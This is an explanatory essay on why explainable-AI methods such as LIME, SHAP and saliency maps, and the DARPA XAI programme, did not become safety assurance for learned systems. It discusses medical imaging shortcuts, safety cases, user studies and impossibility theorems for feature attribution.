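# Why explainable AI research did not become safety assurance for learned systems

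## What explainable AI promised and what safety assurance requires

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on methods for explaining to people why a learned system produced an output. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Between about 2016 and 2021, researchers and funders promoted XAI as the way to make such systems trustworthy enough for high-stakes work in places like hospitals and courts. Engineers already had a discipline for deciding when to trust a machine, called safety assurance, which is the practice of producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in its stated conditions of use. XAI did not become a form of safety assurance. Assurance of learned systems rests mainly on specified requirements, testing, mathematical proof and monitoring, with explanations in a supporting role.

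### A collapsed lung and a heatmap

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to read chest X-rays. The network labels one as showing a pneumothorax, a lung that has collapsed because air has got between it and the chest wall. Next to the X-ray, a heatmap marks in red the pixels that contributed most to the result. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) tested such heatmaps with three radiologists. They judged 160 X-rays, first with only the model's prediction and then with a heatmap added, and rated how useful each map was. As a control, ten of the maps were random noise.

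The map can help the doctor judge the result for this patient. If the red patch lies along the edge of the lung, the doctor can examine that area. If it lies on a shoulder bone, the doctor has a reason to discount the result.

The body that must approve the device has a different problem, because it is deciding about thousands of patients whom nobody has X-rayed yet. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) shows how an overall test score can mislead it. An existing chest X-ray network had an AUC of 0.87 for collapsed lungs. (AUC is the chance that a random X-ray with the condition gets a higher score than a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing.) A radiologist reading the missed cases noticed that many had no chest drain, the tube used to treat a collapsed lung. When the team split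 the test set, the AUC was 0.94 with a drain in the picture and 0.77 without one, so the network did worse on untreated patients, the ones whose lives were in danger. Four in five of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain.

Other networks took the same shortcut. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found across datasets that models were more confident of a collapsed lung whenever a drain was visible, whether or not the lung had collapsed. In 2026, researchers were still testing remedies for it (*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*).

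A heatmap might have caught the problem, because a red patch on the tube might well have made a radiologist suspicious. This is a good argument for having the maps. But a drain runs into the same space as the air it removes, so red in that area would also fit a diagnosis based on the air itself. Even a perfectly clear map describes only one image. The approving body needs the 0.77, which came from sorting patients into groups and counting errors.

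Real approvals also contain counts of correct and incorrect results. In August 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared software from Qure.ai that flags X-rays with suspected collapsed lungs so that doctors can read them sooner. The FDA (2023) summary describes a test on 613 scans from sites that had supplied no training data. The software flagged 190 of the 201 collapsed lungs and correctly left 397 of the 412 other scans unflagged. The summary gives results by sex and age, and the test scans included complications such as hardware in the chest. There is no heatmap, because the stated use excludes directing attention to any part of the image. In May 2024 the FDA (2024) cleared a similar product with the same exclusion, based on a test of 300 cases. Both devices have a modest role, since they only change the order in which X-rays are read and a doctor still reads every one.

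### Why learned components are opaque

Engineers call the network in such a product a learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. Training repeatedly adjusted the network's numerical weights until its outputs matched the labels on the training images, without anyone at the company describing a collapsed lung. The weights can encode any pattern that improves the match, including the presence of drains.

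Reading the weights afterwards helps little, because the internal state of a modern system can consist of millions of interdependent variables, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, borrow a list of three separate barriers from Jenna Burrell: companies hide their procedures, most people cannot read code, and the mathematics of machine learning does not match the way humans reason. Disclosure rules can deal with the first barrier and plain language can help with the second, while XAI took on the third.

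### Kinds of explanation

Most XAI methods explain a trained model's output without changing the model, using a separate procedure after training. The result is called a post-hoc explanation. It may not match what the model computes, and its faithfulness is the degree to which it does. The most common kind of post-hoc explanation is a feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to one output.

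LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many copies of one input with parts missing (words from a text, say, or patches from a picture) and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original, and presents the weights as the explanation. In one of the paper's examples, a model diagnoses a patient with flu. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model's probability of flu is 0.80. Without "sneeze" in the record it drops to 0.50, without "headache" it drops to 0.60, and without "no fatigue" it rises to 0.90. If the other combinations follow the same pattern, LIME will report about +0.30 for the sneeze, +0.20 for the headache and −0.10 for the lack of fatigue.

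*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the features one at a time, and credits each with the resulting change. Because the credit can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all orders. Suppose a model of loan defaults predicts 20% on average, but 70% for an applicant with a low income and some missed payments. Revealing income first raises the prediction from 20% to 30%, and revealing the missed payments then raises it to 70%. In the other order, the missed payments raise it from 20% to 40%, and income raises it to 70%. Income adds 10 points in one order and 30 in the other, so its credit is 20. The missed payments add 40 and 20, so their credit is 30. These credits and the starting 20 add up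 to the predicted 70%.

For a linear model with independent features, the averaging reduces to φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), which is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. Lundberg and Lee also proved that only one set of additive scores meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Exact values take a lot of computation because each extra feature doubles the number of combinations, so in practice software estimates them.

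A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heatmap over its pixels. *GANterfactual* objects that a user who learns which areas mattered still has to work out why. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a dog photograph for which the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence for "transverse flute". Maps can also highlight the wrong place. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest x ray interpretation*, all seven methods located disease significantly worse than human experts did.

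A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have produced a different output. In Wachter and colleagues' example, an applicant who earned £30,000 was refused a loan but would have got it with an income of £45,000. This gives the applicant something to act on, and it can be produced without examining the model's internals. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) describes explanation by example, in which the software shows cases from the data that resemble the one in question. In the hospital, these might be earlier X-rays.

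Rudin would rather do without post-hoc explanation. She argues that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original, so every explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. She prefers inherently interpretable models, which are simple enough in form for a person to follow their actual decision rules. Her example predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, those three rules did about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use and that has more than 130 inputs.

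That is a strong result for tables of meaningful facts about people, but Rudin concedes that interpretability is much more difficult to define for images. A reader can also understand the three rules completely and still not know how often they are wrong.

A more recent approach, mechanistic interpretability, studies a network's internal representations and computations and tests its findings by intervening on them.

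### Helping a user and assuring a system

An explanation should help a doctor make better decisions. The standard is appropriate reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance. If the network is right about 90 X-rays in 100 and the doctor accepts all 100 results, ten of those are overreliance. A heatmap that makes the doctor more comfortable accepting all 100 raises trust without improving any decisions. Acceptance is therefore the wrong measure here, although Ribeiro and colleagues mention, as a point in favour of explanations, that they can make people accept more film recommendations. The review *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* warns that clinicians may accept a wrong classification simply because an appealing graphic comes with it.

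Assurance starts from the system and the harm it could do. Its central document is often a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that British regulators formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers write down an operating domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and claim safety only for those conditions.

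Here is a small example, again with invented numbers. A car brakes by itself for pedestrians, using a camera and a learned classifier.

- The claim is that on dry city streets, in daylight and at up to 50 km/h, the car fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path at most once in 10,000 encounters.
- The argument is that it can fail in only two ways: the classifier misses the pedestrian, or the brakes do not respond. If each happens at most once in 20,000 encounters, the total stays within the limit.
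- The evidence is a count of the classifier's misses over a large sample of encounters like those the car will meet, together with bench tests of the brakes.

Formal verification can add to this evidence by proving mathematically that a model or system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set, for instance that the controller always commands full braking once the classifier reports someone within stopping distance. So can a runtime monitor, which checks conditions during operation and triggers a safe response when they are violated. It might slow the car when the light gets too poor for the claim to hold. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) build arguments of this kind. They break down a safety target for a whole vehicle into a limit on how often its classifier may mislabel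 an input, with inputs weighted by how often they occur in use.

A heatmap that highlights the pedestrian provides no evidence for the figure of one in 20,000. Heatmaps could still be useful earlier on. If they kept highlighting the zebra crossing, the engineers would know to test with people who cross elsewhere.

### Two promises

XAI promised that explanations would help people use a system well and that they would show the system is safe. People have treated these two promises as one from the start. Ribeiro and colleagues did distinguish trusting a prediction from trusting a model, but they offered explanations for both, using a single explanation for a prediction and a representative selection of explanations for a model.

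LIME exposed a serious fault in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them from the atheism group. Ordinary testing had missed the fault because the test data had the same quirk. But finding a fault is much easier than showing there are none. A dozen sensible explanations show only that the model looks sensible in those dozen cases, and safety assurance requires much more evidence than that.

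Doctors and computer scientists have argued over this ever since. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) note the claims that XAI will win health workers' trust and make decisions transparent. They consider rigorous validation a more direct route to these goals and caution against requiring explainability. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) answer such criticisms in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. The 2026 review *Explainable AI in healthcare* still presents explainability as a condition for trustworthy deployment in safety-critical settings.

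The two promises need different tests. Experiments can show whether people decide better with explanations than without them. The safety promise depends on what an explanation can establish about a model and whether a safety case could use it.

### Why 2016

By 2016 deep learning was succeeding at one task after another, and the best-performing models tended to be the hardest to explain. In April of that year the European Parliament adopted the General Data Protection Regulation, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Within months Goodman and Flaxman wrote that it would in effect create a "right to explanation" for people subject to automated decisions, and they called on computer scientists to supply the methods. Lawyers soon disputed this. Wachter and colleagues held that the regulation contained no legally binding right to explanation, and *Enslaving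 the Algorithm* (2018) traced the confusion to the drafting. Article 22 gives people the right to human intervention and to contest the decision, but the words about obtaining an explanation are in Recital 71, part of a preamble that is not itself law. By then the idea had already influenced research agendas. The American military had its own reasons for wanting explanations. Its research agency DARPA announced an explainable AI (XAI) programme in 2016 and launched it in May 2017. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe its two intended users: an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue, and an operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle and needs to know when to rely on it.

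## How the DARPA explainable AI programme was evaluated

DARPA's programme is a good test of the promise to users because DARPA decided beforehand what an explanation should achieve, then paid for experiments to measure it. The agency presented its plan to prospective bidders on 11 August 2016. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, defined the target as an end user who depends on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions and needs to understand the reasons for them. His slides list such a user's questions, including when the system succeeds, when it fails and when to trust it. A safety engineer has much the same questions but wants evidence about the system, whereas the programme aimed to improve the user's understanding. Another DARPA programme, Assured Autonomy, dealt with safety guarantees for systems that learn.

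### Eleven teams and two problem areas

Gunning expected eight to twelve development teams, each with specialists in both machine learning and human-computer interaction, at a cost of $800,000 to $2 million per team per year. DARPA chose eleven. It assigned a separate team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, to develop a psychological model of explanation, and made the Naval Research Laboratory the evaluator. The work ran until 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit.

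The teams worked on two kinds of problem, one for each of the programme's intended users. In data analysis, a system searches large amounts of video, images and text for items of interest, such as two trucks being loaded, and the analyst discards the false alarms. In autonomy, a simulated drone or other agent learns to carry out missions by trial and error, and the operator reviews what it did before assigning more. Five teams worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomy and three on both.

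Gunning and Aha describe three technical strategies. Some teams altered deep networks to learn features people could recognise, or trained another network to write explanations. Others built models with a more readable structure from the start. A third group experimented on finished models from outside, as LIME does. DARPA wanted this range to give future developers a choice of trade-offs between accuracy and explainability. Its chart of these trade-offs, with decision trees at one end and deep learning at the other, is labelled "notional", so the positions on it are illustrative rather than measured.

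### The evaluation model

Gunning and Aha held that no automatic score could settle how good an explanation is, and that the programme had to test its effect on people. The psychology team supplied a model of how that effect should come about. A good explanation satisfies the user and improves the user's mental model, meaning their idea of how the system works. A better mental model leads to better work and to appropriate trust. Each link in this chain got its own kind of test. For the analyst looking for trucks, they would work roughly like this:

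- **Satisfaction:** the analyst rates how clear, complete and useful the explanations are.
- **Mental model:** the analyst predicts what the system will do with a new video, or describes its strengths and weaknesses.
- **Task performance:** the experimenters count how many of the analyst's decisions are right.
- **Appropriate trust:** they count how often the analyst accepts the system's correct flags and how often its false ones.

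The framework also included the accuracy of the model itself and, as "extra credit", whether users could find and correct its errors.

A good result on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a good result on another, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the system flags 100 videos and 80 of the flags are correct. Without explanations, the analyst accepts 76 of the correct flags and 16 of the 20 false ones, so she makes 80 right decisions (76 correct acceptances and 4 correct rejections). With explanations, she still accepts 76 correct flags but only 8 false ones, and makes 88 right decisions, which would be a real success. But the explanations could instead persuade her to accept all 100 flags. She would then make 80 right decisions, the same number as without explanations, while perhaps giving the explanations the highest rating for satisfaction. In all three cases, 20 of the system's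 100 flags are wrong.

The experiments were to compare users' performance under four conditions. Three would use the new system with full, partial or no explanations, and the fourth, a control, would use a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations. Comparing full explanations with none isolates the effect of explaining, and the partial version helps to identify which features of the explanations matter. The control guards against a team making its model easier to explain but worse at the job. Users of such a model might do better with explanations than without them, but still do worse than with an ordinary, more accurate system.

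The evaluator had less control than this design suggests. In the 18-month first phase, each team chose its own test problem and ran its own experiment, using a template from the Naval Research Laboratory. In 2016, Gunning planned for the evaluator to set common problems for all the teams in the second phase. By 2019, Gunning and Aha were saying that the developers and the evaluator would select the second-phase problems. Letting teams choose suits a programme meant to produce many different ideas, but it makes the results hard to compare or combine.

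### What DARPA reported in 2021

Matt Turek of DARPA presented the results in July 2021. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* reports that 12,700 people had taken part in the user studies by then. About 10,800 took part without supervision, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or over video.

Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave decisions, but this measures satisfaction, the measure furthest from safety. Turek concluded that explanations improve performance only when the task is difficult enough for the explanation to help. This is nearly circular, though it does rule out a general benefit to performance. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also hinder performance. The measures could change over time, which a single-session experiment cannot show.

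The most interesting finding for safety is that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. If this held up in real work, explanations would be most useful when a person most needs to step in. However, Turek's list gives no effect sizes, so it does not show how many errors users caught or how many they accepted. The list refers to a May 2019 report on the first phase, so at least some of its findings may come from the earliest experiments.

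Turek also reported that "advisability" raised trust well above the level reached with explanations alone. In this work from the University of California, Berkeley, users gave a self-driving car advice as written rules. He said the advice also made the car safer, but the slide has no crash or error rates. Without those rates, the higher trust could mean appropriate reliance or overreliance.

### The Oregon State studies

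The Oregon State University team came closer than most to assurance. The interface for its project, "Explanation-Informed Acceptance Testing", was meant to help test pilots decide whether to accept a learned agent, a program that makes a series of decisions by itself. DARPA gave the team $7.1 million over four years, according to *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (Frandzel, 2022).

The researchers first ran an experiment to compare kinds of explanation. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues summarise it in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which an agent controls a tank and chooses which of four areas to attack. The 124 participants watched the agent make 14 decisions, tried to predict each one, and at the end described how they thought the agent worked. One group saw no explanations,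 one saw saliency maps of what the agent was attending to, one saw bars showing the rewards it predicted from each action, and one saw both the maps and the bars.

No type of explanation was clearly best. Only the group with both maps and bars described the agent significantly better than the group with no explanations. The bars helped people predict the next move more than the maps did, but results in every group varied greatly from one decision to the next, and people showed no sign of improving with practice. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier studies, later warned that traditional ways of scoring such predictions can mislead, and tried an alternative with 69 participants.

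The team suspected that people could not understand the agent coherently because it had no coherent model of its own world. So they built an agent with such a model for Tug of War, a game based on StarCraft II in which two players buy troops and try to destroy each other's bases. Before each purchase, the new agent lists its options, predicts the opponent's replies and the resulting game state, repeats this for one more round, and estimates its chances of winning from there. The explanation is a picture of this tree of predictions. Because the agent uses the tree to decide, the explanation's faithfulness is hardly in doubt, which is an advantage over most post-hoc explanations.

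*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports a small study in which 11 people saw a tree explanation of an agent that looked ahead and 11 saw an explanation of an agent that did not. The tree group made 48 comments that used the explanation to discuss the agent's reasoning, nine of which reported flaws, compared with 20 comments and four reports of flaws in the other group. The paper also describes a case study, without a comparison group, in which AI experts and developers used such trees to find flaws.

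But after watching people use the tree, the researchers concluded that an explanation was not enough, because users still had to invent a method for working through it. The team borrowed the after-action review, which the US Army has used for training exercises since the 1970s. In the team's version, a facilitator explains the game and the agent's objective. For each decision, the facilitator goes over what should happen, and the user notes what did happen, why it happened and what to learn from it. The user then draws lessons from all the decisions together.

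*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested this procedure on 65 people who knew strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. Everyone saw the same explanation trees, which contained ten known bugs. Thirty-three people were randomly assigned to use the review procedure, and the other 32 searched in their own way. In one bug, the agent predicted two new soldiers of a certain type although it had counted only one building that could produce them, at one per round. In another, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99% after buying one marine but 0.1% after buying two.

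| Average per participant | With the review procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that matched a bug | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The procedure clearly helped. By the averages in the table, its users found about three times as many bugs as the other group. Khanna and colleagues say they were almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but that figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities. The procedure's users also spent significantly longer on the task, so some of the gain may come from extra effort. Because both groups had the trees, the experiment does not show how much the trees themselves helped.

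For safety, the low totals matter more than the difference between the groups. Even with the procedure, the average participant missed more than three quarters of the bugs, although the conditions made them easier to find. The researchers had cut the trees down to parts that contained the bugs and had exaggerated some that people in the pilot studies had failed to notice. They had also told participants that the agent was going to lose and that their job was to find problems in its play. However, sessions lasted only two hours, and the participants were not professional testers. Together, the review group found all ten bugs, while the other group missed one, so a team of reviewers would do better than a single reviewer. But a team still could not tell from the trees how many bugs it had missed.

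Dodge and colleagues concluded that explaining AI is a kind of education and that researchers should stop treating explanations as objects to deliver. DARPA was impressed by the review results and extended the team's funding for a year.

### The psychology team's criticisms

Members of the psychology team reached a similar view about explanations but criticised experiments more harshly. *Top Ten Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems* (Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2022) covers the evaluation of AI in general, but DARPA funded the work and several of the complaints fit its programme. The researchers wrote that too often the only participants are Mechanical Turk workers, and that the tasks are "toy" problems without the complications of real work. They also objected that developers test many hypotheses in one experiment, which requires many conditions and hundreds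 of people, and then treat statistical significance as proof that the system is useful.

They recommended small studies with experienced operators doing realistic work. They argued that if ten people show no clear gain, something is very wrong with the system. They pointed to an older study of the workstation on AWACS, an airborne radar aircraft, as a model. After an analysis found 40 problems with the existing display, 18 operators tried a redesigned one. After about five hours of practice, they did notably better with it than with the old display, which they had used for hundreds of hours.

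This advice is good for finding out whether a tool is worth having, but less good for assessing safety. A study with ten operators can reveal a large improvement, but the operators are unlikely to encounter a failure that happens once in a thousand missions, and the study cannot show how often people would catch it. A safety argument requires large samples tested under realistic conditions. The programme's studies mostly had large samples but lacked realistic conditions.

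Hoffman, Miller and colleagues, in *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (2023), criticised the evaluation model for treating explanation as "spoon feeding", in which the system delivers an explanation and the user absorbs it, understands and comes to trust the system. They thought people explain things to themselves by exploring a system and seeing where it fails. They also thought trust does not settle permanently at a correct level, since it can collapse as soon as the AI makes a mistake that no human would make. If so, a single measurement of appropriate trust at the end of an experiment is a poor guide to how an operator will behave a month later. They acknowledged that some of the research had used realistic cases, including search-and-rescue drones and the diagnosis of collapsed lungs.

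The programme had also assumed that users want explanations. In *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. Only about half said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. The interviewees wanted to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works, and to be able to ask a trusted engineer or vendor. The researchers recruited this small group through their own contacts, so the proportion is only a rough guide.

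### What the programme delivered

The programme produced useful tools, and the more convincing ones help specialists find faults. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for detecting poisoned classifiers, which are image classifiers that an attacker has trained to give a wrong answer whenever a certain pattern appears. The tool generates candidate patterns and a person tests them. According to Turek, a person with the tool did better than the automated detectors of September 2020. At Oregon State, an explanation method showed that a network for recognising COVID-19 in chest X-rays was relying partly on a large letter "R", which only marks the right side of the picture. This is the same kind of fault as the chest drains, and it is valuable to find before anyone uses the network on patients.

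Some methods improved the models themselves. Guided Zoom, from Berkeley, compares the parts of an image that led to a decision with the evidence the network used in training, and corrects the decision if they do not match. The gains were modest, but anyone can check them by counting errors. Accuracy rose from 87.5% to 88.9% at telling similar aircraft apart and from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds.

Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained a network's decisions about collapsed lungs by showing users example X-rays chosen to teach them why the network had made each decision. Radiologists could then predict the network's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had a collapsed lung. This is a success by the programme's standards, since the doctors had a good mental model of the network, but a doctor who correctly expects it to answer "no collapsed lung" may still not know whether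 that answer is right.

### Using the results in a safety case

User experiments could supply evidence for a safety case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone proposes a dangerous route on one mission in 1,000, and that operators who see its explanations reject 60% of those routes. Dangerous flights would then fall to one in 2,500. Tests of appropriate trust could produce a figure like the 60%, but they would have to use trained operators working at normal speed, with dangerous routes as rare as they are in service. People who know that an experiment is about finding faults will look harder than an operator whose last 900 missions went well. The one-in-1,000 rate has to come from testing the drone, and measuring what users understand cannot replace that testing.

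By 2021 DARPA was considering audiences beyond end users. One of Turek's slides adds developers, policymakers and regulators, and its timeline of where explanations might be useful, also labelled "notional", includes system acceptance testing and regulatory reviews. The programme's framework included measures of user satisfaction, understanding of the system, task performance and appropriate trust, but none of whether regulators who saw the explanations would approve safe systems and reject dangerous ones.

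## What explanation methods can show about a model

A safety claim either covers every input in the operating domain or sets an upper bound on how often the system fails there. LIME, SHAP and saliency maps produce local explanations, which cover one input each. A local explanation can be completely accurate about its input and still miss a safety-relevant failure on another.

### One input and the whole domain

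Take an invented steering controller that reads ten sensors, only two of which affect its output. The first reading, x₁, is the correction the car needs, positive for left and negative for right. The seventh, x₇, measures glare from 0 to 1. The car steers by

f(x) = x₁ − 20·x₁·ReLU(x₇ − 0.9)

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Without glare, the ReLU term is 0, the output is x₁, and the car steers correctly. In full glare, the ReLU term is 0.1, so the output is x₁ − 2x₁ = −x₁. The car steers just as hard in the wrong direction.

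Now an engineer asks for an explanation of one decision on a dull day, when x₇ = 0. The gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each input changes very slightly, is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₇. Both numbers are right, because glare has no effect near this input, and a faithful explanation has to leave it out. LIME would give the same answer if the glare in its altered copies of the input stayed below 0.9. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they acknowledged that features that matter to a model overall may not matter near a particular input.

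SHAP does slightly better because it compares the input with others. If glare readings are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and x₁ averages zero at every level of glare, SHAP credits x₁ with 0.95 and x₇ with 0.05 for the input x₁ = 1, x₇ = 0. Most engineers would ignore the 0.05. One who took it seriously would learn that a lack of glare strengthens the steering a little, which is true on average, but would not learn that the car can steer backwards.

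An explanation of a decision made in full glare would reveal the problem immediately, but the engineer would first need an input with full glare, and the output for that input would be visibly wrong without any explanation.

Collecting many explanations is of limited help in checking whether they match the model. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) considered an outside auditor who sees a sample of a company's decisions with their explanations. The auditor wants to know whether the explanations match the model, since a provider can manipulate them. An explanation like LIME's amounts to a simple rule plus a region around the input where the rule should hold, so checking it requires other cases from the same region. If each region contains one case in a million, a sample of 10,000 will almost never include a second case for a given explanation. Bhattacharjee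 and von Luxburg proved that the auditor needs more data as the regions shrink, and with many features the regions are often exponentially small. They recommend giving auditors access to the model itself. Even a successful audit would show only that the explanations match the model, and the model could still be dangerous.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

The steering example is one hand-picked function, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for an input and its average output over some reference data (the baseline). It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's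 function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the real one.

Completeness requires the scores given to a model's features to add up to the difference between its output and its average output over a reference group. Suppose a lender's model uses only income. It gives an applicant a 70% chance of approval, and the average over the reference applicants is 50%, so income must score +20 points. Income gets that score whether the chance of approval rises or falls with income near this applicant, so the applicant can't tell from the score whether earning more would help.

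The theorem extends this to models with many features, under two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and some of the reference data lies outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

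Then for any behaviour near the input and any score, some possible model has both. The model can do whatever it likes nearby and make up the difference far away. Formally, for any test that uses only the feature's score,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In a test of whether a network reacts to a watermark on X-rays, sensitivity is the chance of detecting an actual reaction, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting none. Both are measured on the model that gives the worst result. A coin flip gets 50% on each, and always answering "yes" gets 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity. No method of using attribution scores can guarantee better results than this kind of guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on survival. Even a score of exactly zero does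 not justify that conclusion.

Training might never produce the least favourable models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. For one very simple family of curves, they proved that the sign of the score gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested how well explanation methods predict whether raising a single feature would raise the output, and whether the output is sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing on images. The image test was harsh because it treated single pixels as features, while people look at whole patches.

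The theorem does not rule out everything. Every common method is correct for linear models. The plain gradient is fully reliable for questions about sufficiently small changes, as it was for the steering controller. A user can also run the model many times. Bilodeau and colleagues considered ten pixels that might form a watermark and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly. They calculated that about 20,000 runs would detect a reaction to the pixels with over 90% probability and no false alarms. This is testing, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

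A newer result covers more kinds of explanation. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how far an explanation narrows down what the model could be. The paper starts with all the functions the model might be, keeps those that give the same output as the model for the input being explained, and then keeps only those that would also get the same explanation. It defines the explanation as informative if this last set is less complex than the one before, measuring complexity by how well the functions in a set can fit random noise. If the explanation is uninformative, the remaining functions can behave on other inputs in as wide a variety of ways as before.

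Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative when all one knows is that the function is differentiable, and SHAP is uninformative for decision trees when their depth is not limited. These explanations become informative given a guarantee that the function changes slowly and smoothly, that the tree is shallow, or that the same explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are "meaningless" without such guarantees, which goes too far for some purposes. In Wachter and colleagues' example, a loan applicant who is told that an income of £45,000 would have been enough learns a true and useful fact about one other input. For a safety claim, though, Günther and colleagues' point holds. Somebody has to establish the smoothness or simplicity across the operating domain first, perhaps by formal verification, and that evidence would provide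 most of the support for the claim.

### Does the explanation depend on the model at all?

Theorems about possible models do not rule out explanation methods working well on real ones, and researchers have been testing whether they do since the early years of XAI. In the best-known test, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrew the saliency map each time. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that describes the network should change.

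When the network's layers were randomized, the maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the network's last image-processing layer to locate the image regions that raised the score for a class. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the output back to the pixels, did not change. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the pixel scores became unrelated to the originals almost immediately, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in the map after many layers had been randomized.

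In a second check, the team shuffled the training labels, so a network could only memorise them and did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Some of the maps looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without access to the network, so a convincing picture is poor evidence that a map is faithful to the network.

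Later work narrowed the problem to certain methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* found in 2021 that every method it tested that left the gradients unmodified responded when the model's weights were randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the same check to a new kind of image model, whose maps changed as they should. The check is easy to pass, however, because a method that produced new random noise for every network would also pass.

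A stricter test checks whether the highest-scoring features drive the output. Researchers often delete those features and measure how far the output falls, but they have to fill the gaps with something, such as black pixels or a blur. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the choice of filling changed the ranking of six attribution methods. Part of the problem is that the model never saw such altered images in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that the scores predict the effects of specified input changes within a stated tolerance and that the model's training included inputs with changes of that kind.

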